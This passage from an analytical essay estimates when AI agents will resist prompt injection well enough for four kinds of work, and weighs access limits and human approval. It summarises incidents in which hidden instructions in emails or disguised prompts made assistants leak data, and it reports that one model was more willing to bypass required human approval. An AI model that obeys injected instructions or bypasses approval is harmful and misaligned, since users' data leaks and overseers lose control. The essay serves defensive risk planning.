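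Restricting an agent's access takes less effort. An assistant that can write only to people in its owner's contacts can't forward mail to a stranger, though it also can't reply to a new customer. An assistant that can read only one folder can expose only that folder. These limits remove some of the convenience owners wanted from an agent, which is presumably why owners tend to loosen them.

Requiring human approval preserves more of the agent's abilities but takes up people's attention. Suppose the agents in the earlier example ask for approval on 1% of their million daily emails, and each decision takes ten seconds. Reviewers would spend about 28 hours a day on these requests. If all of the 0.2 compromises a day with Opus 5 led to a request, one request in 50,000 would come from a successful injection. People who approve thousands of harmless requests will probably stop reading them carefully.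 If they catch half of the malicious ones, approval reduces successful attacks by as much as one halving of the injection success rate.

Human approval works much better for rare and important actions. If a company makes 50 large payments a day, someone can spend two minutes checking each one and finish in less than two hours. Software that the model can't bypass has to enforce this check. Telling the model to ask first isn't enough, since Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass required human approval.

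### Agents that people already use

Companies have deployed agents before attack success rates have fallen to a level that anyone has shown to be safe. Agents already read email, browse the web and write code for many people, and developers are giving them more freedom. Auto Mode is now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a classifier makes many of the decisions that users once made.

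Researchers have repeatedly broken such products. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit just by sending the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could follow instructions hidden in the email and leak internal data, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

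The attack on Superhuman's email assistant followed in January 2026. Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, was among the products broken in the ten days in July that Constantin describes. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported two more cases in the same week. Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked a password, and a researcher at the security company Adversa got xAI's assistant, Grok, to leak users' chats and other personal information by disguising the instructions so that filters did not recognise them. The researcher had told xAI in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the article was published.

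All of these were demonstrations by researchers. They show that attackers could have stolen data from widely used products, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals do so, so we can't use them to estimate the hostile share in the expected-harm calculation. The Grok case does show that a known weakness can stay open for about two months, which is longer than the fast halving time. A more resistant model doesn't help customers much if the product around it stays vulnerable.

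Agent developers recommend limits that they don't always enforce. OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires a login, to check carefully what they approve, and to give narrow instructions. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in 2025, it blocked the agent from financial sites and had it ask before making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Opus 4.5, called injection "far from a solved problem" and said the company aims to build agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk of it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre goes further and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

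These recommendations and the record of incidents suggest that, since people already use agents for some tasks, the useful question is which tasks to give them.

### Dates for four kinds of work

The table extends the illustration of one million emails a day. It starts from Opus 5's 0.2% in July 2026, keeps the hostile share at one in 10,000 and assumes no safeguards. Each row has a different limit on how many compromises the company will accept. The dates show when the model's resistance alone would meet that limit. The last column shows how much protection the company would have to add if models stopped improving.

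| Kind of work | Accepted compromises | Fast: halving every 39 days | Slow: halving every 1,130 days | Stalled: protection to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and drafts that a person checks | one a day | already met | already met | none |
| Actions that someone can undo, such as filing and scheduling | one a month | November 2026 | 2034 | 6-fold |
| Messages to outsiders and small purchases | one a year | March 2027 | 2045 | 73-fold |
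| Large payments, permanent deletion and release of confidential records | one a century | December 2027 | 2066 | 7,300-fold |

The starting model matters as well as the pace. A company that used GPT-5.6 Sol would start from 3.1 compromises a day. It wouldn't yet meet even the first limit, and at the slow pace it would reach one compromise a year in about 2057.

There is some evidence that the fast pace continued at Anthropic, at least for known attacks. Between the releases of Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, the success rate of single attempts on the updated IPI benchmark fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, or about one halving every five weeks. Both figures are rounded and include some answers from Opus 4.8. The improvement was much smaller against the stronger version of Shade, whose success rate in coding without probes fell from 86.87% to 56.87% over the same three months, or about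 0.6 of a halving.

The dates in the fast column are therefore too early for a company that expects skilled attackers. If the carry-over from fixed to adaptive attacks is 0.5, every wait doubles, and the date for messages to outsiders moves from March to November 2027. Few trends in software security have continued for a dozen halvings, and this one must slow if some attacks rely on plausible lies that the agent can't check, so the December 2027 date for large payments deserves very little confidence.

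The slow column is also a poor guide to when companies will be able to use agents, because it covers only the model. Filing and scheduling need only a sixfold reduction, which an undo button and a decent filter might provide today. Messages to outsiders need a 73-fold reduction. Auto Mode exceeded that in the browsing test, and a company that doesn't trust the result can limit the agent to approved recipients, though a person would then have to handle messages to anyone new.

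No published safeguard has shown a 7,300-fold reduction, and a test would need an enormous number of scenarios to show one, even if it recorded no failures. For the most damaging actions, it makes more sense to plan on a design like CaMeL combined with human approval, whichever column turns out to be right. A company can start doing this now for payments, which are few enough for someone to check. This is much harder for an agent that must read thousands of confidential records and correspond with strangers about them, and the current trend gives no reliable date for letting an agent do that alone.
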